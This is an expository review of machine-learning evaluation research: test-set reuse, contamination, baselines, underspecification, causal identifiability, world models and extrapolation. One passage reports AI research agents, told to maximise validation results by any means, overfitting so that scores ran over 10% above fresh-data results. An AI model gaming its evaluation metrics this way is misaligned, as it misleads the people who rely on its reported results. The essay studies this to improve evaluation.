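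The bias can be much larger if people use earlier scores to design later submissions. Suppose the test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions and 1,000 classifiers answer by tossing coins. The best will score about 51.6%. Someone who knows all 1,000 scores can reverse the answers of every classifier that scored below half, then take a majority vote of all 1,000. The vote gets about 60% of the test questions right but only half of any new ones. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) demonstrates this bias on synthetic data and proposes letting researchers consult held-out data only through an algorithm that limits how much they can learn about it.

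Ordinary research seems to inflate test scores far less. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five image and language tasks. In each run they tried 30 random combinations of settings, then picked the best model by validation accuracy and the best by test accuracy. Picking by test accuracy inflated the score on every task, but often by less than other sources of noise, such as how the data was split. The two methods frequently picked the same model, and the ranking of architectures hardly changed when all of them were tuned on the test set.

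They also review what happened when researchers collected new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, mostly because the new photographs came from a slightly different distribution, but the models' ranking barely changed. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes a similar result for the competition site Kaggle, where rankings on public data predicted rankings on private data very well.

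One explanation is that successful methods can be described briefly. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested this in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, using AI agents that do machine learning research. One agent developed a model using validation scores, a second summarised the method in at most 32 tokens, and a third tried to reproduce the result from only the summary and the training data. The third agent largely succeeded, so the summary must have contained whatever the first agent needed from the validation data, and so short a summary can't hold much information about individual examples. The compression bounds described earlier use the same reasoning.

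The researchers then gave agents direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation result by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, that result was more than 10% better than the result on fresh data. The gap disappeared when other agents worked from short summaries.

Leaderboards that give more detailed feedback may also be easier to overfit. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) analyses leaderboards that rank models on several criteria under any weighting. It proves that, over a range of conditions, the test set needed to keep such rankings reliable grows exponentially with the number of criteria.

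### Test questions in the training data

The test set is no longer held out if its questions are in the training data. This can easily happen with language models, because developers collect text from the internet and many tests are public. If a model would otherwise get 60% of the questions right but has memorised the answers to a quarter of them, it scores 70%. A larger test with the same share of leaked questions reduces the standard error but leaves the score 10 points too high.

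In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025), researchers deliberately trained BART and T5, two older language models, on the public test data of nine of the ten tasks in HELM Lite, a well-known collection of language tests. They then tested the models on the remaining task, and repeated the experiment with different tasks left out. The models got strong leaderboard scores on the tasks they had trained on but showed no meaningful ability on the task left out.

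### Baselines

Even an honest test score may mean little without something to compare it with. Surazhsky, Elovici and Brafman (2026), in *Persistence Floors*, show this for networks that predict how a scene will change. Such a network turns each video frame into a list of numbers and predicts the next list. A common score is the share of variance explained,

$$1-\frac{A}{S},$$

where $A$ is the network's mean squared error and $S$ is the error from always predicting the average.

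One of their own networks, built for navigation, explained 97.94% of the variance, while copying the previous frame's numbers explained 99.62%. The network's squared error was therefore 5.4 times that of copying (2.06% of the variance against 0.38%). Copying does well because consecutive frames are nearly identical. If the correlation between them is $\rho$, copying explains a fraction $2\rho-1$ of the variance.

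Surazhsky and colleagues recommend reporting $1-A/B$, where $B$ is the error from copying. The score is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one only as good as copying. The navigation network scores about −4.4. The four publicly released networks they tested all beat copying at predicting images, but of 14 recent papers that gave a score for prediction quality, 11 reported no simple baseline.

A model's held-out loss is easier to interpret when we know the lowest possible error as well as the error of a baseline. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes a measure called *completeness*, the share of the achievable improvement over a naive baseline that a model delivers. If the baseline's error is 0.40, the lowest possible error is 0.10 and the model's error is 0.16, its completeness is 0.24/0.30, or 80%. A lookup table is a good way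 to estimate the lowest possible error if the data contain many outcomes for each input. With photographs or long texts, inputs almost never repeat, so researchers have to use the best flexible model they can train instead.

A model can be complete in this sense and still be of little use for changing anything. Liang gives the example of a model that predicts which countries will escape poverty. A government would gain more from a model that identified how countries develop, because the government could then try to bring about development where it wouldn't otherwise have happened.

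### Equal scores, different behaviour

Early in an epidemic, nearly everyone can still catch the disease, and the number of infected people grows at a rate of $\beta-1/D$, where $\beta$ is the rate at which an infected person infects others and $D$ is how long infections last. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both with $\beta=0.3$ per day and $D=10$ days and with $\beta=1.2$ per day and $D=1$ day. Both settings fit the early case counts equally well, including counts from any early days held out of training. But in the standard model of an epidemic, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first setting and about 1.5% with the second.

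The example comes, with different numbers, from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different predictors with about the same held-out performance. To look for this, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, then a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random numbers used during training. Their accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was almost no help in predicting its accuracy on pixelated ones.

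A larger classifier, first trained on 300 million other images, did much better on damaged images but was still underspecified. Its standard deviation was only 0.8 points for pixelated images, but it was 1.9 for images with very low contrast, compared with 0.8 for ResNet-50.

D'Amour and colleagues also studied *shortcuts*, cues that help predict the right answer in the training data but are not what the task is about. They trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. To test for reliance on gender stereotypes, they checked whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and likewise for other professions. They then correlated each version's preferences with the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation was about 0.3 for some versions and 0.7 for others, although all scored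 between 0.87 and 0.90 on the ordinary test.

In that experiment, the data hardly favoured either kind of version, so an engineer could test the networks on damaged images or gender stereotypes and keep a version that passes, with little or no loss of ordinary accuracy. Sometimes, though, the data favour the shortcut. One network for diagnosing skin cancer relied heavily on the ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink carries the doctor's judgement, which may rest on information that isn't in the photograph, so the best possible predictor for that distribution has to use it. More photographs from the same source would only strengthen the network's reliance on the ink. There would be no ink in a clinic where the network is used before a doctor has examined the patient.

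ResNet-50 and BERT are long out of date, but researchers still find models that perform similarly in some conditions and differently in others. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compares networks that have the correct causal structure built in with networks that don't. Both kinds predict environments containing several agents. When they could observe everything relevant, they had similar errors in altered environments. The built-in structure helped when they could observe only part of the environment, or when its layout changed. So even a test under changed conditions may miss a difference that another change would reveal.

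### Different processes behind one distribution

More data would settle some of these ambiguities, but not all of them. Suppose that $X$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and that it causes $Y$:

$$Y=0.8X+\text{noise},$$

where the noise is normal, independent of $X$, and has variance 0.36. The variance of $Y$ is then $0.64+0.36=1$, and its covariance with $X$ is 0.8. Now reverse the process, so that $Y$ comes first, with mean 0 and variance 1, and $X=0.8Y$ plus the same kind of noise. Both variances are again 1 and the covariance is again 0.8. These numbers and the zero means completely determine a joint normal distribution, so the two processes produce exactly the same one. So does a third process, in which $X$ and $Y$ don't affect each other but share a hidden cause of suitable strength.

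Under all three processes, the best prediction of $Y$ is $0.8X$, with a mean squared error of 0.36, so anyone who observes $X=2$ should expect a $Y$ of 1.6. The processes differ only when somebody intervenes to *set* a variable, overriding whatever normally determines it.

| Process | Mean of Y after setting X to 2 | Mean of X after setting Y to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 1.6 | 0 |
| Y causes X | 0 | 1.6 |
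| A hidden cause affects both | 0 | 0 |

A network that always outputs $0.8X$ has the lowest possible population loss in each case, so its loss can't show which row of the table is true, however many examples we test it on.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, prove a general result of this kind. They distinguish three levels of question: what to expect after seeing something, what would happen if we did something, and what would have happened if we had acted differently. Their *causal hierarchy theorem* states that, for almost every causal process, even complete knowledge at one level is not enough to answer some questions at a higher level. A process chosen at random has zero probability of being an exception. There are no exceptions between the first two levels, because for every process there is another that produces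 the same observations but responds differently to some intervention.

An absence of correlation can be misleading too. In one of their examples, doctors treat a patient if two hidden coin tosses match, and the patient recovers if the first coin is heads. Half of the treated patients recover and so do half of the untreated ones, so the treatment looks useless. But suppose the treatment would cure patients whose first coin is tails and second is heads. Doctors never treat these patients because their coins don't match, so the benefit never appears in the data. Treating everybody would raise the recovery rate from one half to three quarters.

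Assumptions can narrow down which processes could have produced the data. If we knew that one variable affected the other linearly, with no hidden cause, and that the noise was *not* normal, the shape of the joint distribution would show which variable affected the other. A network's inductive bias might also happen to favour the true process. But the conclusion that the network has learned the process would then rest on the assumptions or the bias, and a low loss doesn't show that either is correct.

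### Data that carry causal information

A builder of language models could fairly object that their training text includes reports of interventions in many systems, such as drug trials, physics experiments and attempts to repair engines. If researchers report setting $X$ to 2 and finding that $Y$ averaged 1.6, a model can learn the direction of the effect from the text. In statistical terms this is still observation, since the model only receives text, but the people who wrote it had intervened in the world, and their interventions are part of the process that produced the text.

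Data from several environments can help even if nobody ran an experiment. Suppose that in a second environment the variance of the cause is 4 instead of 1, and nothing else has changed. If $X$ is the cause, the best prediction of $Y$ is still $0.8X$. If $Y$ is the cause, the best prediction becomes about $1.1X$. Comparing the two environments shows which variable is the cause, as long as we know that only the cause's distribution changed. D'Amour and colleagues cite several methods that look for such stable relationships to try to avoid shortcuts like the ink marks.

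This is a good answer to the most pessimistic view, because the theorem rules out learning causes from observations of the variables alone, and large text collections contain much more than that. But text can supply causal facts only about things that people have investigated and described, and it contains many mistaken claims about causes. Learning causes from raw measurements is harder still. In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, interventions in the training data helped models handle more agents, but learning causal structure from correlated sensor readings with few interventions remained impractical.

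### What robust performance requires

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask what a system must have learned if it still makes good decisions after someone intervenes to change the process around it. In their setting, an agent observes some variables, makes one decision, and receives a score that depends on the decision and the state of the world. They prove that if the agent decides optimally under a large enough set of interventions, its decisions alone are enough to reconstruct the causal process behind its score, including variables it never observes.

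The proof looks for points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose the agent has to guess whether $Y$ is 0 or 1 and can't see anything. We set $X$ to 1 and announce that, with probability $q$, we will also force $Y$ to be 1. If $Y$ would otherwise be 1 with probability $p$, its total probability of being 1 is

$$q+(1-q)\,p.$$

An optimal agent switches its guess from 0 to 1 when this probability passes one half. If we raise $q$ gradually and the agent switches at 0.375, then $p$ must be 0.2. If we then set $X$ to 0 and repeat this, and the agent switches at 0.167, $p$ is 0.4. So changing $X$ from 0 to 1 lowers the probability that $Y$ is 1 from 40% to 20%, and we learned this causal effect just by watching the agent guess.

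The result depends on several assumptions. The agent must do well under every *local intervention* on the variables, meaning any change that fixes, shifts or otherwise transforms a variable without reference to the others, and under random mixtures of such changes. It knows which change has occurred but can't retrain. The best decision must depend on how the world behaves, since otherwise the agent could ignore the world. The agent's decision must not affect the variables that determine its score, as when a forecaster predicts the weather. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, have since removed the last assumption, which extends the result to agents that change their surroundings, such as robots. The theorem also fails for some rare, finely balanced processes.

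We can still recover an approximate causal model if the agent's decisions fall slightly short of the best. The model's error is roughly proportional to the shortfall, and we may miss weak effects. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would reveal part of the causal process, but their theorems don't cover that case.

The theorem doesn't prove that accurate networks learn causes, because it requires good performance under a vast number of distributions, and a low held-out loss shows good performance under only one. In the example with three processes, the network that outputs $0.8X$ is optimal on held-out data, but if $Y$ causes $X$, its prediction is wrong when someone sets $X$. The theorem also doesn't show that training can produce a robust agent. If the training data and the learner's assumptions don't determine the direction of an effect, no training method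 can guarantee good decisions under interventions whose outcomes depend on that direction.

"Learned" has a limited meaning here too. Richens and Everitt prove that the agent's decisions contain the same information as a causal model, but not that the network stores one in a form we could find. They note that researchers disagree about whether language models that do well on tests of causal reasoning actually reason about causes. Checking what a network has learned is easier when we already know the true rules, as with planetary orbits and board games.

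## Do accurate predictors learn the rules of the world they predict?

A *world model* is a representation of the state and rules that produce a domain's observations. In a board game, the state is the position of the pieces, and the observations might be the moves that players call out. One reason to expect accurate predictors to learn world models is that a compact account of the process often predicts best. If a game offers five legal moves at every turn, the first twenty moves can be played in about $10^{14}$ ways, so a table of past games soon stops being useful in a new one. But a board of 64 squares, each empty, black or white, takes only about 100 bits to describe, and a few rules turn that description into a list of legal moves. A network that tracks the board and applies those rules can predict legal moves in games that were never in its training data.

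### A board inside a network trained on moves

Othello is a game of this kind. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, which starts with four discs in the middle. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and all trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves doesn't include the colour changes, so a reader has to work them out to know which moves are legal.

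Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on lists of moves from Othello games. Each move was one of 60 tokens, and the network got no information about the rules or about which squares are neighbours. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction in new games was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when they removed all games starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data.

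To look for the board, they used *probes*, small classifiers that learn to read some fact from a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes between input and output. At the best layer, a two-layer probe was wrong about the contents of only 1.7% of squares. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda warns that such evidence is only suggestive, because a powerful enough probe could extract the moves from the activations and compute the board itself. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of squares in an untrained network, so it evidently couldn't compute the whole board from the moves by itself.

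Changing the activations gave stronger evidence. Li and colleagues adjusted them until the probe decoded a different colour for one square, then let the network finish its computation. If the network uses its representation of the board, its new predictions should match the legal moves on the altered board. Compared with those moves, the original predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors and the new ones 0.12. For altered boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

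A *linear* probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, had failed to recover the board, with an error of at least 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly when discs were labelled as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. The rules treat the two colours alike, so this description suits the task better. A disc's colour depends on both its owner and whose turn it is, and no weighted sum of those two facts can give the colour. Adding a fixed vector to the activations also flipped a disc in the network's representation, and this worked as well as the earlier method.

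In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models. They report matching the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, without using labelled examples.

Even in Othello, the network seems to use some shortcuts as well as a representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues found that, in the second half of the game, the correct legal moves were often represented at an earlier layer than the complete board. Empty squares become more likely to be legal moves as the board fills up, so a simpler rule may be enough by then.

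### What a capable agent must contain

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general argument that doesn't depend on looking inside a network. Its theorem varies the goal in a fixed environment, whereas the earlier theorem about robust agents varied the environment and kept the task fixed.

The environment has finitely many states, and taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $P$. The agent sees the state and receives goals with up to $n$ steps, such as reaching one state and then another. Suppose that, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Then the agent's choices alone determine each transition probability with an error of at most

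$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof again uses the point where the agent switches its choice, this time between two targets. For example, suppose pulling a lever opens a door with a probability we don't know. We ask a robot to pull it 100 times, after first choosing one of two targets: the door opens at most $k$ times, or it opens more than $k$ times. A competent robot picks the more likely target. If we raise $k$ and the robot switches from "more than" to "at most" at about 30, the lever must open the door about 30% of the time. For a probability of 0.3 and $\delta=0.1$, the bound is about 0.07 for goals of 101 steps and 0.007 for goals of 10,001 steps.

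An agent that pursues only immediate results doesn't need such a model. To maximise the chance of reaching a given next state, it has to identify the best action but doesn't have to estimate how likely that action is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind can't be used to derive useful bounds on the probabilities.

In small experiments, the 2025 paper recovered fairly accurate transition probabilities even from agents that failed completely at some goals, provided the agents did well on average at long goals. Its theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that see only part of it. Like the earlier theorem, the 2025 result shows only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it.

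The theorem is a good reason to expect world models in agents that reliably achieve long and varied goals, but accurate prediction alone doesn't meet its conditions.

### Legal turns on an impossible map

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple game to show why legal next moves are weak evidence of a world model. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until all the columns are full. A model that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions without keeping any record of the board. Two very different boards can allow the same moves for hundreds of turns before the difference affects which moves are legal.

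Two proposed tests compare longer continuations. The *compression* test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether a model accepts the same continuations after both. The *distinction* test takes sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the model accepts the continuations that distinguish those states.

The researchers tried the tests on transformers trained to give directions between intersections in Manhattan. Each training sequence named a start and a destination, then listed turns such as "north" and "east". Some networks trained on shortest routes, some on shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and some on random walks. All of the networks chose a legal next turn almost 100% of the time, and a linear probe recovered the current intersection from their activations in more than 90% of cases. To test robustness, the researchers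 sometimes replaced a network's chosen turn with another legal one, as if a road were closed, and checked whether the network still found a valid route.

| Training routes | Compression score (1 is perfect) | Valid routes, no detours | Detour at 1% of turns | Detour at 10% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

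The first network usually found the shortest route between two places, but it couldn't recover from a few unexpected turns. The network trained on random walks handled such turns much better, probably because random walks include turns that efficient routes avoid. Still, the map the researchers drew from its routes contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

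The same tests support part of the Othello result. The network that Li and colleagues trained on random games did well on both tests. Another of their networks, trained on a much smaller set of championship games, usually failed to recognise when two openings led to the same board. Human experts reach only a narrow range of positions, so a network can predict their games while tracking less of the board.

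### Accurate orbits without gravity

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which allowed accurate predictions. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force,

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of two bodies, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Newton's account also applies to problems other than orbits. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would make the same step from Kepler to Newton.

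They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions from earlier ones. On new solar systems, its $R^2$, the share of variance explained, was above 0.9999. Unlike some of the video predictors described earlier, it beat the simplest baseline, which repeats the last position. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the baseline's.

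The researchers then *fine-tuned* the network, which means training it further on a new task, to output the force on each planet. In one test they supplied the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system, and the network's predictions for the remaining points were poor. In another, they fine-tuned it on about 10,000 simulated systems and used *symbolic regression*, an automated search for a formula that reproduces a set of numbers, to find the law implied by its answers. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different laws. Two of them were

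$$F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))\quad\text{and}\quad F\propto\sin\!\left(r+8569.2+\tfrac{1}{m_1}\right).$$

As a check, they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that predicts from the two most similar examples. Symbolic regression on its predictions found Newton's law for all five samples.

This check was arguably unfair to the network, because a planet's own mass has practically no effect on its orbit in these simulations, so no network could work it out from the positions. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by supplying two true forces from every test system. Once the law is known, one force and one distance are enough to calculate the combined effect of the masses. In the test on our own solar system, they also removed the masses from the problem by scaling the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, and the network still did badly.

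### Learning a new task from a few examples

The force experiments tested for one quantity. In the same paper, Vafa and colleagues propose a more general test called the *inductive bias probe*. As the no-free-lunch theorem implies, a few examples never determine the answers for new inputs, so the way a network generalises from those examples shows which functions it favours. A network whose inductive bias matches a world model should generalise according to the true state.

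Take a counter that starts at the first of five positions on a line and can move right, move left or stay. "Right, right" and "right, right, right, left" both take it to the third position. The probe starts with a network that has learned to predict legal moves in this world, then works as follows:

1. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 sequences of moves, each with the label of its final position.
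3. Record the labels that this copy gives to new sequences.
4. Repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.

If the network bases its labels on positions, it should give the two sequences above the same label in every repetition, and should often give different labels to sequences that end at different positions. Each property has a score from 0 for an uninformative network to 1 for a perfect one.

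The transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same position alike and 0.68 for separating different positions, although its predicted moves were always legal. An LSTM, an older kind of network that updates a running summary after each token, scored 0.78 and 0.92. In Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, while an identical network not trained on the game scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, learning to predict moves had not made the transformer any more likely to generalise based on the board position.

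For orbits, the new tasks were simple functions of the masses, relative positions and velocities. The fine-tuned copies often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

The Othello networks seem to have relied instead on the set of legal next moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to draw the board, it often drew the wrong one, but the legal moves on that board frequently matched those on the true board. The probe gave a similar result, with the transformer scoring 0.46 at separating different boards when they had the same legal moves and 0.63 when they did not. This fits the training objective, because the loss on the next move doesn't depend on differences between boards that allow the same moves. However, boards with the same legal moves presumably also look more alike, which could account for some of the difference in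 scores.

These findings conflict with the earlier ones less than they seem to. The linear probe that recovered the board so accurately needed around 100,000 training examples, whereas the inductive bias probe gives the network only 100. A network can represent the board without relying on it when it learns a new task from so few examples. Random labels are also a harsh test, because two boards that differ by one disc may get opposite labels. On a more natural task, deciding which colour has more discs, training on Othello moves raised the transformer's accuracy from 75% to 96%.

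### Kepler or Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the orbit result to the design of the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the network had to learn the order of the bins from data. Liu and colleagues found that a linear probe could recover a bin's location from its embedding in the trained network with an $R^2$ of only 0.86. Without accurate locations, a network can't compute accurate distances, and so it can't compute forces.

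They trained new transformers that took coordinates as ordinary numbers. With this change, small errors accumulated as the networks used their own predictions as inputs, and a simulated planet might fall into the sun or fly away. Adding random noise to the inputs during training largely fixed this. With the best amount of noise, these networks predicted better than the best networks that used bins, whatever the size of the dataset.

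The new networks still didn't learn Newton's account until the researchers limited how much of the past they could use. If a planet's position is $\mathbf{r}_t$ at step $t$, and the steps are a short time $\Delta t$ apart, Newton's laws give approximately

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1}=2\mathbf{r}_t-\mathbf{r}_{t-1}-\frac{GM\,\mathbf{r}_t}{\|\mathbf{r}_t\|^3}\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $M$ is the mass of the sun, which sits at the origin. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of gravity. Suppose $GM=1$, $\Delta t=0.2$, and the planet has just moved from $(0.980,-0.199)$ to $(1,0)$. A straight line would take it to $(1.020,0.199)$. Gravity moves that point 0.04 towards the sun, to $(0.980,0.199)$, which is where a planet on a circular orbit would be. Two positions are enough, so Liu and colleagues tried a network that could see only the last two, and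 compared it with one that could see 100.

| Positions visible | $R^2$ of linear probe for forces | $R^2$ of linear probe for the shape of the ellipse | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | lower |

With the longer history, the network apparently fits an ellipse to the past positions and continues along it, as Kepler did. Its predictions are more accurate because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two points. So an engineer choosing between the networks by held-out loss would pick the one that represents the forces less well.

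A single planet orbiting an undisturbed sun follows an ellipse, so a network that has learned Kepler's ellipses has learned something true about the process. The difference between learning the ellipse and learning a force law would matter if another star passed by and disturbed the orbit, because only the force law would still apply. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a model of the underlying mechanism can generalise to situations radically unlike the training data.

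This is convincing evidence that transformers can represent Newton's law, but it is a less convincing reply to Vafa and colleagues' main claim, that accurate prediction doesn't by itself produce such a representation. The researchers chose a history of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law. Their simulations were also easier, because the sun always had the same mass and the force per unit of planetary mass therefore depended only on the planet's current position. The sun's mass varied tenfold in the original simulations, and it can't be inferred from two positions, so a network given only two would lack information it needs.

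### Video models and physical laws

Video generators are a harder case, because they have to learn both the objects and the laws from raw pixels. *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2025) trained such models on simulated objects moving in two dimensions. The models generalised perfectly to new videos from the training distribution, and larger models did better on new combinations of familiar elements. But they failed on motion outside the range of the training data, and scaling did not fix this.

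In those cases, the models imitated the closest training example instead of applying a general rule. Kang and colleagues found that colour counted most in determining which example was closest, followed by size, velocity and shape. A model trained only on red balls and blue squares would therefore match a blue ball to the squares. This ordering is sensible for finding similar pictures but poor for predicting motion, which doesn't depend on colour.

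Kang's models trained on simple simulations, but larger and newer generators have similar trouble. *The Flip Test* (2026) tested 11 of them, including Google DeepMind's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, on pairs of starting frames that should lead to opposite outcomes. Only two models did better than chance overall, and none did on simulated scenes. A model can score below chance by predicting the same outcome for both frames, because it always gets one wrong, while random guesses sometimes get both right. Larger models, newer versions and specialised training helped little.

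Other tests suggest that the failure is partial. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) found that video models trained only to predict pixels learn to reproduce physical laws to varying degrees. According to *Apple-π* (2026), models do better on scenes governed by one law than on scenes where several laws act in turn. If a ball falls and then hits another, for instance, a model has to carry the ball's speed at the end of the fall over into the collision, and current models do this poorly.

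Some of the missing knowledge may already be in the models. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) trained probes on the activations of video diffusion models and could recover physical quantities and whether a scene was physically plausible, even when the videos the models generated broke the same physical laws. As in Othello, finding information in a network doesn't show that the network will use it for a given task.

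It is also unclear how far Kang's explanation, that models copy the nearest training case, applies to large generators. *PhysWeep* (2026) tried to test it by asking models for motion outside the usual range, but some rarely produced anything measurable. One model's 110 attempts at a swinging pendulum yielded only one clip that passed the study's checks.

### From small networks to frontier models

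Apart from the large video generators, most of these networks are small, and researchers trained them from scratch on a single domain. The largest taxi network had 1.5 billion parameters. A frontier language model has trained on physics textbooks, programs that simulate orbits and many worked problems, so it doesn't need to discover Newton's law from coordinates. We would like to know whether it applies the law when nobody mentions it.

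In an appendix to the orbit paper, Vafa and colleagues tried a small version of this test on three reasoning models from 2025, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each prompt, they listed 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun at the origin, gave an "outcome" for ten of them, and asked for the remaining outcomes. The outcomes were the sizes of the gravitational force, but they didn't tell the models this. Within one solar system, this force is a constant divided by the squared distance from the sun, so anyone who recognised the rule could find the constant from a single known outcome and calculate all the others.

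Most of the predictions were poor, and symbolic regression again failed to find Newton's law, although the formulas it found were simpler than those for the orbit network. All three models could surely have stated the law if asked, which suggests that a model that can state a law may still not use it where it applies.

However, this is weak evidence about frontier models in general. The test covered only five solar systems, and the models had to write out hundreds of small numbers, so some errors may come from the tedious arithmetic rather than a missing idea. Running the full inductive bias probe would have been too expensive, and the models weren't available for the fine-tuning it needs. Stronger models have since replaced all three.

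Vafa and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern when they gave language models puzzles about how three people might be seated in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the full arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted different further clues after each, so its compression score was only 0.21. None of the eight models tested scored above 0.53.

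The small-network results show that a model can predict almost perfectly and still have an incoherent world model. The reasons aren't specific to small networks, since a next-token loss doesn't reward a distinction that has no effect on the next token. However, we can't infer from these results how often today's largest models have incoherent world models.

But frontier models also differ from the small ones in ways that should help them learn underlying structure. In both the taxi and Othello experiments, the networks with more varied training data learned much more of that structure, and frontier models train on far more varied data than either experiment used. Developers also train frontier models to carry out long tasks, and the theorem of Richens and colleagues requires success at such tasks. However, the theorem applies only where the agent is competent. An agent that reliably reaches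 long and varied goals in software must encode a good deal about how software responds to its actions, but the theorem guarantees nothing about its model of planetary motion.

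## What happens when a learned model is used outside its data or optimised against?

The training loss has no term for inputs that aren't in the data, so it doesn't constrain a model's outputs there. Suppose every training input lies between 0 and 1 and every label equals its input. One function returns its input unchanged. Another does the same up to 1 but returns 1 for anything larger. Both have zero loss on the training data and on held-out data from the same range, but for an input of 3 the first outputs 3 and the second outputs 1. Very rare events in the data have only a small effect on the loss. If one case in 100,000 is a violent storm and a forecaster's squared error on it is 100 times the usual, the average loss rises by about 0.1%.

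Inputs can fall outside a model's training data because conditions change, as when the weather breaks a record. This can also happen because someone searches for the option the model rates highest and finds one that it rates wrongly.

### Storms stronger than any in training

Weather forecasting is a good test of extrapolation because AI models can be compared with physics-based programs, which solve the equations of atmospheric motion and don't learn from past weather in the same way. AI models learn to predict the next state of the atmosphere from ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's past weather. They now match or beat the physics-based programs on most headline scores, according to a review of 73 studies by Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*.

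Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether such a model can learn about violent storms from weaker ones. Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centre, so they retrained the FourCastNet model without any sample in which sea-level pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed almost all cyclones of Category 3 and above, and a quarter of the data. For a control version, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms. They then tested both versions, and a third trained on all the data, on 20 Category 5 storms, whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals.

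The control and the fully trained version forecast these storms fairly well. The version trained without strong storms forecast pressures barely below 980 hPa. When a forecast began with a storm stronger than any tropical storm in its training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken. Its scores for global weather were about the same as those of the other two, so comparing average losses would not have revealed the problem.

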